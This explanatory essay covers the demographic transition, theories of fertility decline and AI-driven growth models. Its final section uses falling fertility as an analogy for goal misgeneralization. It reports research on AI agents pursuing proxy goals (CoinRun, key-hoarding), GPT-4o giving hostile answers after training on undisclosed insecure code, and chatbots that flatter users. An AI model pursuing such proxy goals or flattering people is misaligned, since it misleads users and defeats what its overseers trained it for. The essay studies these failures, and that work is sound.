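# The demographic transition in AI growth models and in arguments about goal misgeneralization

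## What the demographic transition is and why fertility fell

The demographic transition is the fall in death rates, and then in birth rates, that accompanies economic development. Before it, women in most societies had five or more children, but many of those children died young, so populations grew slowly. During the transition, death rates fall first while birth rates stay near their old level, often for a century or more, and the population multiplies. By the end, nearly all children survive and women have about two or fewer.

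Economists use the demographic transition to explain why world economic growth stopped accelerating after thousands of years of speeding up, and to ask whether AI workers could restart the acceleration. Writers on AI safety use it as an example of how natural selection, an optimizing process, produced minds that pursue their own goals. Both arguments depend on what happened to fertility and why, and demographers still disagree about the causes.

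### The stages in Sweden, and the world since 1950

Sweden is the usual example of the demographic transition because it has counted its births and deaths since 1749, longer than any other country. The figures below are yearly rates per 1,000 people, rounded for the years before 1960.

| Period | Births | Deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1751–1800 | 34 | 27 | 7 |
| 1850 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| 1900 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
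| 1935 | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| 1960 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| 2024 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

Our World in Data's *Demographic transition* divides the process into five stages. In the first, birth and death rates are both high, as in eighteenth-century Sweden, where famine pushed deaths above 50 per 1,000 in 1773. In the second, death rates fall but birth rates do not, roughly as in Sweden in 1850. Birth rates fall in the third stage (1900 to 1935 in Sweden), and both rates are low in the fourth. The fifth stage covers whatever comes next. Statistics Sweden's *Sweden's population in summary 1960-2024*, the source for the 1960 and 2024 rows, gives some idea of that stage. Births exceeded deaths by only about 7,000 in 2024, so migration supplied about four-fifths of the year's population growth.

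Demographers prefer to compare countries by their total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at the current birth rates for each age. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant where few people die young. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, put the world rate at about 5 in 1950. It reached 5.3 in 1963, according to StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World*. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for 2024, and StatisticsTimes gives about 2.2 for 2026. World population, now 8.3 billion, still grows by 0.83% a year because the large generations born in the high-fertility decades have reached childbearing age.

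*Terra Incognita*, an August 2026 working paper by Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, argues that world fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, though the margin is so small that the answer depends on the second decimal place. The replacement level for the whole world is nearer 2.20 births per woman than 2.1, because more girls in poor countries die before they can become mothers. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that on the paper's numbers world population peaks at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN's medium projection has it reaching 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

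Part of the case for the earlier date is that 37 countries recently recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. But these figures imply that those countries account for only about an eighth of the world's births. The UN's own estimates, which Our World in Data republishes, stop at 2023, and the next update is due in July 2027, so any figure for 2026 is a projection. In *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, an interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde had earlier picked 2023 as the likely year of the crossing. The date is probably uncertain by several years in either direction, though the downward trend is not in much doubt.

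### Why fertility fell

The classic explanation came from Frank Notestein, a Princeton demographer, in 1945. Notestein argued that societies with high mortality survived only if they had many births, and that their religious doctrines, marriage customs and family organization pushed people towards large families. Better food and sanitation cut deaths quickly, but births fell later because the customs changed slowly. Urban, industrial life eventually weakened those customs. Factories took over work that families had done at home, children in cities cost more to educate and earned less, and women found work and status outside the household.

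If modernization works like that, fertility should start falling at roughly the same level of development everywhere. Ansley Coale and colleagues tested this province by province in the Princeton European Fertility Project, which began in 1963. They divided the number of births to married women by the number those women would have had at the rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious community that practised no birth control. They dated the start of the decline to the point at which this ratio had fallen by a tenth. They found no threshold level of development at which the decline began. Fertility started falling in France around 1800, when France was a poor farming country with high infant mortality. In England, the first industrial nation, the decline didn't start until the 1890s, at about the same time as in Hungary, where some 70% of men worked on the land, compared with about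 15% in England. Fertility tended to fall at similar times in provinces that shared a language or religion, even where their economies differed, which suggests that the idea of limiting family size spread through conversation and example.

John Brown and Timothy Guinnane objected in 2007 that a province is too coarse a unit of analysis. A single average for a city and its countryside can hide the economic differences that drove the decline. The Princeton results are therefore strong evidence against a fixed threshold, but much weaker evidence against economic causes.

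John Caldwell, an Australian demographer with long experience of fieldwork in West Africa, thought that high fertility did not depend on custom, because each additional child made parents better off. Where children work on the farm from an early age, later send money home and finally support their parents in old age, wealth flows over a lifetime from the young to the old. Once parents spend more on a child than they will ever get back, they would be better off economically with no children, and they have the few they do for other reasons. Caldwell's 1976 paper attributed this reversal to mass schooling and imported Western ideas, which led couples to put their own children ahead of their wider kin and could do so well before industrialization. This explanation fits the Princeton dates better than Notestein's does. But a 1994 study by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan casts doubt on Caldwell's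 starting point. Kaplan added up the food that people of each age produced and ate in three South American groups with high fertility, and found that it flowed from old to young. Food is only part of wealth, but economic gain from children does not seem to explain why families stayed large in those groups.

Oded Galor and David Weil turned the question into a choice between more children and better-educated ones. A parent in their model, published in 2000, has one unit of time to divide between earning and bringing up children. Each child takes a share τ of that time merely to raise, and a further share e if the parent educates it. The parent cares about consumption and about the children's combined earning power, with a weight γ on the children. Preferences of the standard form that Galor and Weil use lead people to devote a constant share of their resources to each thing they value, so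 the parent spends exactly γ of the time on children. With n children, n(τ + e) = γ, and therefore

n = γ / (τ + e).

If γ = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, then with no education n = 0.2/0.1 = 2. If educating each child takes another 0.1 of the parent's time, n = 0.2/0.2 = 1. Each child in the model has a single parent, so the population doubles every generation when n = 2 and stays the same size when n = 1.

The wage does not appear in the formula because a higher wage lets the parent afford more children but raises the earnings lost to each hour of childcare in the same proportion. In this model, a higher return to schooling therefore lowers fertility, while higher income alone does not. Raising e from 0 to 0.1 doubles the cost of a child and halves the number of children, so it is worth doing only if it at least doubles what each child can later earn. Galor and Weil claim that faster technical change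 eventually made schooling that valuable, because education helps people cope with unfamiliar techniques.

Very poor parents behave differently because they must first earn enough to live on. If that takes 90% of a parent's time, only 10% is left for children and, without education, n = 0.1/0.1 = 1. If wages rise until subsistence takes 80%, n = 2. Income raises fertility up to that point and then has no further effect, so the model covers both the period when higher incomes led to more people and the later period when they no longer did.

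Sascha Becker, Francesco Cinnirella and Ludger Woessmann (2010) found some direct evidence for the trade-off in Prussian county records from 1849, before fertility there began to fall. More schooling went with fewer children, and each affected the other. More recent data give the trade-off less support. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found that rising education does not explain why output per working-age adult has risen where birth rates fell. MIT's summary of that work, *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), reports no evidence that fewer births lead to more investment per child. These findings do not refute the trade-off, because in Galor and Weil's model a rising return to schooling causes both lower fertility and more schooling, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues studied the consequences of low birth rates. Still, one would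 have expected the trade-off to be more visible in their results.

None of the three accounts fits the latest declines well. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split the fertility of 236 countries since 1950 into a component common to all of them and a separate trend for each country. The common component peaked in 1978. The national trends now drive the decline, with 219 of them negative and none levelling off. The fall is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), a blog post on the paper, suggests birth control as a possible cause, with long lags because practical access often came late. For rich countries, Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, favour an explanation based on "shifting priorities", in which new norms about work, parenting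 and leisure have made parenthood less central to adult life.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick propose, as a conjecture, that large organizations and formal credentials make it harder to have a third child and easier to have none, and that this way of life has now spread to countries that are still poor. Small changes in behaviour then have a large effect on fertility because children come in whole numbers. If half the women in a generation have one fewer child than they otherwise would have, its fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. Evolutionary anthropologists have other explanations, some of which treat a small family as a way of setting up richer descendants.

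No single cause seems likely to explain the fall in fertility in both rural France in 1800 and Thailand today. In all these accounts, though, more output no longer brings more people past some point in a society's development, and that result matters more for the economics of growth than the cause does.

### The loop between ideas and people

Before the transition it did bring more people, and more people may in turn have brought more output. Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993. One half of it is an idea production function, an equation for how fast technology improves:

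growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. If λ is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The term A^(−β) represents how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. Kremer assumed that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, so L can stand for the whole population.

The other half is Malthus. Let output be A L^(1−θ), where θ is land's share of output. Land is fixed, so each further worker adds less than the one before, and income per person is A L^(−θ). Now suppose that people respond to any income above subsistence by having more children until the surplus is gone. Income per person then stays constant, and L must rise as A^(1/θ). Putting that into the first equation gives a growth rate of A that varies as

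A^(λ/θ − β).

With λ = 1, β = 3 and θ = 0.2, the exponent is 5 − 3 = 2. Doubling technology makes new ideas 2³ = 8 times harder to find but supports 2⁵ = 32 times as many people to look for them, so technology grows four times as fast. Growth of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. With an exponent of 2, the time left until that date is 1/(2g), where g is the current growth rate, so growth of 0.1% a year leaves 500 years.

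If θ is 1/3 instead, growth no longer accelerates. A doubling of technology supports only 2³ = 8 times as many people, which exactly offsets the eightfold rise in difficulty, so growth continues at a constant rate. If land's share is larger than 1/3, growth slows down. A fifth and a third are both defensible values of θ for a farming economy, so growth in a Malthusian world does not necessarily accelerate.

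Kremer had two kinds of evidence that growth accelerated in the real world. First, over most of the period from a million years ago to the 1960s, population grew faster when it was larger. Second, rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the world into separate regions of very different sizes. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. The ranking is striking, but it covers only five regions, and they differed in much besides population, including which plants and animals people could domesticate.

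After the demographic transition, more output no longer leads to more people. If L stays constant and β = 3, each doubling of technology divides its growth rate by eight. Some forecasts of explosive growth from AI depend on machines restoring the feedback loop that population growth once provided, since output can buy more machines.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Three scientists at the University of Illinois had extrapolated the loop to its end long before Kremer modelled it. In *Science* on 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running into its limits. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

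N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

In von Foerster's formula, the population N becomes infinite when the year t reaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Each doubling takes about half of the time remaining before that date. Von Foerster and his coauthors joked that our descendants would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, and Time reported that he did not really believe it would happen.

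The curve corresponds to a population growth rate roughly proportional to population. In the model above, the growth rate varies as L^(λ − βθ), and the first set of numbers gives an exponent of 0.4, while von Foerster's fit requires about 1. Population reaches infinity in finite time with either exponent, but the growth rate rises faster with population in the historical fit.

The forecast was fairly accurate for a generation. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway from the forecast's publication to doomsday, world population was slightly ahead of the curve. By then the growth rate had already fallen. It had peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, above what the curve required at the time, and this early lead hid the later slowdown for some decades. For 2000 the formula gives 6.9 billion people, growing at 3.7% a year; the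 actual population was about 6.1 billion, growing at about 1.4%. For 2020 it gives nearly 27 billion, but the actual population was just under 8 billion.

Population growth began to slow in the 1960s because fertility fell, from 5.3 children per woman in 1963 to about 2.2 now, while the world was getting richer. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, ties the equation's failure to this slowdown. *End of the world in 2026?*, which refits the equation's curve, attributes the failure to a missing limit on resources, as Malthus would have. That explanation fits the slowdown less well, because scarcity should have raised the death rate. Life expectancy instead rose from 46 years in 1950 to about 74 in 2026, which by itself would have made the population grow faster.

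## How Roodman, Davidson and Jones use the transition

World output growth slowed much less than population growth did, so a curve like von Foerster's might still describe the economy. David Roodman tested this in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. A year later his colleague Tom Davidson argued that the demographic transition had stopped growth from accelerating and that AI could make it accelerate again. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has studied what happens to growth if population shrinks, and how much AI might change that.

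### Roodman's model of world output

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted an equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form it is

growth rate of Y = c Y^B − d, plus random shocks.

Y is output, c and d are constants, and B is the scale effect, which measures how strongly the economy's growth rate depends on its size. If B is zero, growth is steady apart from the shocks. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If we ignore d, each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by about 46%.

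The shocks represent events such as epidemics and let Roodman calculate a range of dates for the "explosion" to infinity. The median is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could boom or collapse, though he does not think output will become infinite. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a boom.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plainer account of the same work, Roodman explains that he chose output over population because output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate. The choice makes little difference for most of history. His output figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, and before 1500 he filled gaps in income per person by assuming that it rose and fell with population. The two series diverge mainly in the last two centuries. When he fitted the model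 to population, the median explosion date moved to 2175. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility, which he treats as a "surprise", meaning that it was unlikely under the fitted model. He does not claim that this fall broke the feedback between output and growth.

Recent output has also been lower than the model's median prediction. Roodman compared each observation with the range his model predicted from earlier data. The 1820 observation was at the 95th percentile, those for 1870 and 1913 were above the 90th, and those since 1960 have been low. Davidson reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that the observations from 1990 onwards lie between the 20th and 30th percentiles, and that the model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, about twice the actual average of the previous two decades. This run of high observations followed by low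 ones suggests that the equation omits something systematic, so the date of 2047 deserves little weight.

Roodman also built a model with several inputs, in which better technology reduces fertility. With each doubling of technology, a given amount of output adds 7% fewer people. The economy still explodes in his simulation, but this is a weak test of the demographic transition, in which higher output stopped producing more people. In the model, doubling technology also doubles output, so the total number of people added still rises by 87%.

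### Davidson's argument that AI workers would restart the loop

Davidson calls an input to production accumulable if its stock rises when output rises. Capital is accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labor was accumulable too until about 1880, when fertility in the richest countries began to fall despite rising incomes.

Doubling the number of workers and machines doubles output, since one could build a second copy of every factory. If technology doubles as well, output quadruples, because any number of factories can use the same idea. As long as higher output raised all three inputs, each round of growth could make the next one faster, but without extra workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

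AI could remove that limit. If machines can replace every worker, output is

Y = A K,

where K is the stock of machines and other capital, and A is technology. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of capital wears out each year, capital grows at the rate sA − d. Better technology therefore raises the growth rate permanently.

Suppose s is 20%, d is 5% and A is 0.4, which means the capital stock is worth two and a half years of output. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 3% a year. If A doubles, capital grows by 11% a year. Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output above 30% a year. With technology improving by a steady 1% a year, this economy would take about 145 years to reach that rate. If machines also do the research, and ideas become harder to find as quickly as in the earlier examples (β = 3), it would take a little under 70 years. Both calculations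 assume that machine workers cost as much as ordinary capital does today. Cheaper ones would shorten both times.

In June 2021 Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He combined a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time with a chance of over one-third that explosive growth would follow. Elsewhere in the same report he gave an overall figure of about 30%, though these numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Without sufficiently advanced AI, he thought growth would probably slow as population growth did.

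### Did the transition end the acceleration?

Davidson argues that ideas becoming much harder to find would not have been enough to stop growth from accelerating. Jones had matched 10,000 years of history with a β of about 0.5, while data on twentieth-century research suggest about 3. In the models Davidson examined, growth accelerates at either value if population responds to output and land's share of output is below about a third. If population instead grows at its own pace regardless of output, growth settles at a steady rate for either value.

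The dates fit Davidson's account fairly well. Income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900, soon after their birth rates began to fall. World output fell behind Roodman's curve after 1960, around when fertility began to fall worldwide. But these two coincidences are modest evidence, and he accepts that the cause remains uncertain.

There may also have been no long acceleration to end. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has proposed that growth rose in a single slow step between about 1500 and 1900. The data for earlier periods are so poor that growth could have been flat for thousands of years, and Roodman's high readings for the nineteenth century are what one would expect from a step. Davidson still thinks the loop between people and ideas was important, partly because of Kremer's comparison of isolated regions. He adds that anyone who believes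 growth has risen in steps needs a reason to rule out another one in the future.

The calculation with Y = A K does not use ancient data, however, so someone who rejects the loop as an account of history could still accept that an economy run entirely by machines would grow faster and faster. The demographic transition makes Davidson's conclusion easier to believe, but the conclusion depends much more on whether machines can replace workers.

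### Jones on a shrinking number of researchers

If machines cannot replace researchers, falling fertility has a more troubling consequence. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens to living standards if population declines indefinitely. He used the idea production function and let the number of people looking for ideas shrink at a rate η. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

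A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β).

A₀ is today's technology, A* is the ceiling and g is the current growth rate of technology. With λ = 1, β = 3, g = 2% and η = 1%, the ceiling is ∛7, or about 1.9, times today's level.

The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all future researchers together do as much work as today's number would do in 100 years. When β is 3, the cube of technology rises in proportion to the total research done. With technology now growing at 2% a year, a year of research at today's level adds 3 × 2% = 6% of the cube's present value, so 100 such years add 600% and bring the cube to 7 times its present value.

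Jones's own examples start from 1% growth and put final income 60% to 90% above today's. If the number of researchers stayed constant, there would be no ceiling. In the example with 2% growth, technology would double in about 117 years and keep improving, but more and more slowly.

Jones does not claim that such a decline is certain. Because ideas cross borders, the relevant population is that of all the countries that produce them, which may eventually include the whole world. World population is still growing, and the number of researchers could keep rising for some time after population peaks if a larger share of people do research.

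The formula does not include AI, but AI researchers would add to total research effort. If they made that effort ten times as large and it still shrank by 1% a year, the ceiling would rise only from 1.9 to 3.9 times today's level. If their numbers grew fast enough to keep total effort from shrinking, there would be no ceiling. A large one-time gain in research productivity therefore matters much less in the long run than a research workforce that can keep growing.

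### How long human tasks could delay the gain

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will accelerate growth. He expects "weak links", essential tasks that machines cannot yet do well, to slow this acceleration. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, modelled an economy in which every task is essential and tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. If output from 10% of tasks stays the same, infinite output from the other 90% multiplies total output by only 2.7. With infinite output from 99% of tasks, the multiple is 7.2. Moving workers to the remaining tasks would help, but those tasks would still hold growth back.

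Their preliminary March 2026 version gives two forecasts. If machines keep improving relative to people at the pace seen across American private business since 1950, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be under constant growth. If machines throughout the economy instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

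Population still matters in the slower forecast. Jones and Tonetti use a number, Φ, to measure how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce one another. Suppose that the share of tasks needing people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth is then

Φn / (1 − Φ),

where n is population growth. In the private-business forecast Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year, after a very long delay. If population stops growing, the formula gives zero. In the computer-industry forecast Φ is about 2, and growth explodes even with a constant population. So an economy in which machines do nearly everything could still depend on the birth rate for its long-run growth, unless the feedback is strong enough. The assumption that population grows by 1% a year also looks generous, since world growth is already below that and falling.

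Which of these forecasts is right depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and the historical evidence on this is rough. Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". The blogger Bayesian Investor, responding to their paper in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

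Davidson has since returned to the question with three economists. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes other fields more productive. Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. Better technology speeds up further research, and higher output funds more of it. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

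The simplest case is a single field, AI software. Suppose that software twice as good lets the same computers do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers, L, then rises in proportion to the level of software, A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. In 2021 Davidson cited data implying a β of only about 0.15 for machine-learning software, compared with about 3 for the economy as a whole. If that estimate is roughly right, automating AI software research could have a much larger effect than the field's share of the economy suggests.

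In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, growth reaches a singularity, or infinite output, within six years. This requires AI to automate all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, but Jones and Tonetti doubt that it will. Both teams accept the feedback loop and disagree mainly about how soon people will stop being essential to it.

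The private-business forecast is probably too slow because it assumes that AI will improve machines no faster than earlier technologies did. The six-year result assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it does not show that the explosion is six years from now.

### Do fewer people mean slower growth?

Jones's ceiling depends on the premise that fewer people produce fewer ideas. Acemoglu and colleagues find that output per working-age adult has risen where birth rates fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the premise, because a country with fewer births can gain in ways unrelated to ideas. If its workforce shrinks by 10% while its capital stays the same, each worker has more equipment. With capital's share of output at 40%, output per worker rises by about 4%.

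The effect on ideas would hardly appear in a comparison between countries. If a country has 1% of the world's researchers and loses a tenth of them, the world loses only 0.1%. Other countries use the same ideas, so the loss affects them too and cancels out in the comparison. Jones made a similar point in 1997, in a passage Davidson quotes, when he wrote that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore provide evidence against the view that low birth rates soon make a country poorer, but little evidence about the effect of a worldwide decline in researchers.

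American history is harder to explain with Jones's theory. Roodman notes that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a fairly steady rate. Davidson answers that other changes made up for it. He cites estimates by John Fernald and Jones that the rising share of people doing research accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, and better education for another 20%. Neither can rise forever, so slower population growth may yet slow income growth. The number of researchers has kept growing despite lower birth rates, so nobody has yet observed what happens to worldwide technical progress when that number falls.

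## Falling fertility as an example of goal misgeneralization

Some writers on AI safety see the fall in fertility as a warning about training AI. Their argument has four steps.

1. Natural selection favoured traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's success in passing on copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives.
2. Selection produced minds that want sex, status, food and children, because ancestors who wanted these things left more descendants.
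3. Contraception and wealth separated those wants from fitness. People can now satisfy most of them with one child or none.
4. Training an AI on a target therefore need not produce an AI that pursues that target, especially once its circumstances change.

Natural selection has no intentions, so "target" is shorthand here for whatever a process of selection or training tends to increase.

### Who makes the argument, and on what evidence

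*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the argument its technical vocabulary. It calls a training process a base optimizer, and calls the system it produces a mesa-optimizer if that system also searches for ways to reach some goal. In its example, natural selection is the base optimizer and the human brain is the mesa-optimizer. People do things that natural selection never acted on, such as building computers, and they care little about how common their genes become, so their new behaviour can be bad for their fitness. Hubinger and colleagues offer the decision not to have children as "a possible example". They argue from human motives and don't use contraception or birth rates. In a footnote they call the comparison "an evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny.

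They also explain why selection would produce desires for substitutes for fitness instead of a desire for fitness. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Disliking pain takes much less computation. Early humans also couldn't learn about DNA through their senses, so the genome would have had to encode the concept.

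*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares, adds contraception to the argument. Soares expects that an AI's abilities will at some point extend far beyond its training while its good behaviour does not, a change he calls a "sharp left turn". In his example, our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, since they couldn't yet reason about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they invented condoms instead of starting to eat and have sex for the sake of fitness. Soares does not mention birth rates either.

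Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky repeated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The economist Robin Hanson's summary, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists ice cream, sucralose and sex with contraception as tastes that would have been very hard to predict. The book's online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, mainly uses examples about food. Squirrels hoard nuts without planning for winter, and people like sugar because sweetness once went with nutrition. The supplement claims that eating only the tastiest foods would now make it harder to find a mate and have children, but it does not mention the fall in fertility.

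*Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, uses the explicit premise that "birth rates are dropping everywhere" to conclude that evolution failed. The best-known versions of the argument are earlier and do not use the demographic transition.

### Goal misgeneralization in a video game

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places,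 the character still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In every training level, going right earned the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The agent did not ignore the coin completely, since it missed it somewhat less often than a player who couldn't see it would have. The part of the network that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that predicted future reward had learned to assign high value to a location, so the network did not have a single wrong goal.

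The formal definition has two conditions. Reward in the new environment must be low, and on average

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

where τ is the sequence of situations and actions. The left side is the probability of that sequence if the system is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals according to how plausible each was beforehand. The right side is the same average for mechanisms without goals. An agent that blunders into the first obstacle also earns a low reward, but nothing in its behaviour suggests a goal, so its failure is one of ability.

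One can use the same method to infer which goal an agent has. Suppose "coin" and "right" start out equally plausible, and that a coin-seeking agent would run past a misplaced coin 10% of the time and a right-seeking agent 90% of the time. After one miss the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "right", and after two they are 81 to 1. In the original levels both goals lead to the same behaviour, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long one watches.

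A little variety in training largely solved the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reported an agent that learned to seek the coin by practising in the changed levels without any reward.

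Another of Langosco's experiments is closer to the human case. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Wealth and status may be like those keys, in that they once helped people raise children, and people keep pursuing them well past the point where they help.

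Researchers have since found messier examples in language models. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it did not disclose. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code in the training data but changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for teaching. What a model learns from an example thus seems to depend on what the example implies about the model's purpose. But the bad answers don't serve a single goal, so the result fits the definition of goal misgeneralization less neatly than CoinRun does.

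Yudkowsky and Soares see the CoinRun pattern in chatbots that flatter their users. "Do what is helpful" and "do what makes people say you are helpful" fit the training data equally well, and they think current models have learned the second.

### Motives and outcomes

The evolutionary argument contains two claims about people: that they do not aim at genetic fitness, and that they now fail to achieve it. Only the second depends on the demographic transition. The first was already true when fertility was high. A Swedish farmer with six children in 1750 was not trying to maximize copies of his genes, just as the CoinRun agent was already heading right when it was collecting every coin.

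The claim about motives is well supported. Soares points out that people would fight any attempt to replace their enjoyment of good food with a calculation of its effect on fitness. Dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 biological children, far more than any ordinary family could have. Most men don't try to copy him. The example is limited because donors compete for a limited number of recipients, but men who cared mainly about their genes would at least try to donate. What people want is still close to fitness, since many want children and some go through years of fertility treatment to have them. But it isn't the same as fitness, since others adopt, at great cost, children who carry none of their genes.

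The claim about outcomes is harder to establish because it requires a standard of success. Birth rates alone don't provide one, since selection depends on how many descendants people leave relative to others over more than one generation. Demographers have to measure whether small families leave fewer descendants.

Langosco's definition of goal misgeneralization requires both low reward and apparent pursuit of another goal, so human motives alone don't make people an example of it. Those motives are enough to make people an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call pseudo-alignment, in which a system's goal agrees with the training target on past data but would diverge from it in some other environment.

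The third step of the argument also overstates the role of contraception. The French decline began long before modern contraceptives, and people have had some means of birth control for thousands of years, so something must have made them want to use it more. If sex without pregnancy fully explained the decline, the desire for sex would have stopped leading to children, just as running right stopped leading to the coin when the coin was moved. But if fertility fell because children became more expensive or other pursuits more attractive, people are weighing several evolved wants against one another and choosing children less often.

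Dynomight scored modern people on seven ancestral wants, from avoiding hunger to looking after children, to see how well those wants have survived. The average was 8.2 out of 10, with status at 10 and parenting at 7. Dynomight admits the numbers are made up, but they make it plausible that the wants have changed much less than their effect on the number of births.

### Has natural selection failed at all?

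Jacob Cannell thinks that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he counts gene copies and puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species. Dividing 8.3 billion people by a few hundred thousand chimpanzees gives about the same ratio. Cannell adds that if intelligence tended to defeat reproduction, we should find the ruins of earlier species whose intelligence led them to stop having children. But as far as anyone knows, only one species has ever built cities, so the absence of other ruins is only weak evidence for his view.

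Readers replied that selection increases a gene's share of the population, not necessarily total numbers. For example, a gene might give its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, while each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility. In a population of fixed size, the gene would spread until everyone had it, even if the species then died out. Cannell answered that humans do well by any reasonable measure and that only extinction would count as failure.

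Cannell's objection is about outcomes, and it is a good reason not to call human evolution a failure merely because fertility has fallen. But a large population built up in the past does not show that people are still doing well by selection's standard. The objection hardly affects the claim about people's motives. Cannell thinks some people, such as nobles concerned with their bloodlines, have pursued something like fitness, but he accepts that selection did not make humans optimize for fitness alone and says such a design would probably have worked badly. A comment on *Are humans misaligned with evolution* also separates outcomes from motives, arguing that human genes have copied themselves very successfully without giving people that goal.

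The online essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* offers a more speculative defence. If people had wanted children more strongly, they might have had less time for the work that led to industry, and the population might be smaller today. One reader objected that nobody could measure this, whereas anyone can easily see that people have far fewer babies than they could.

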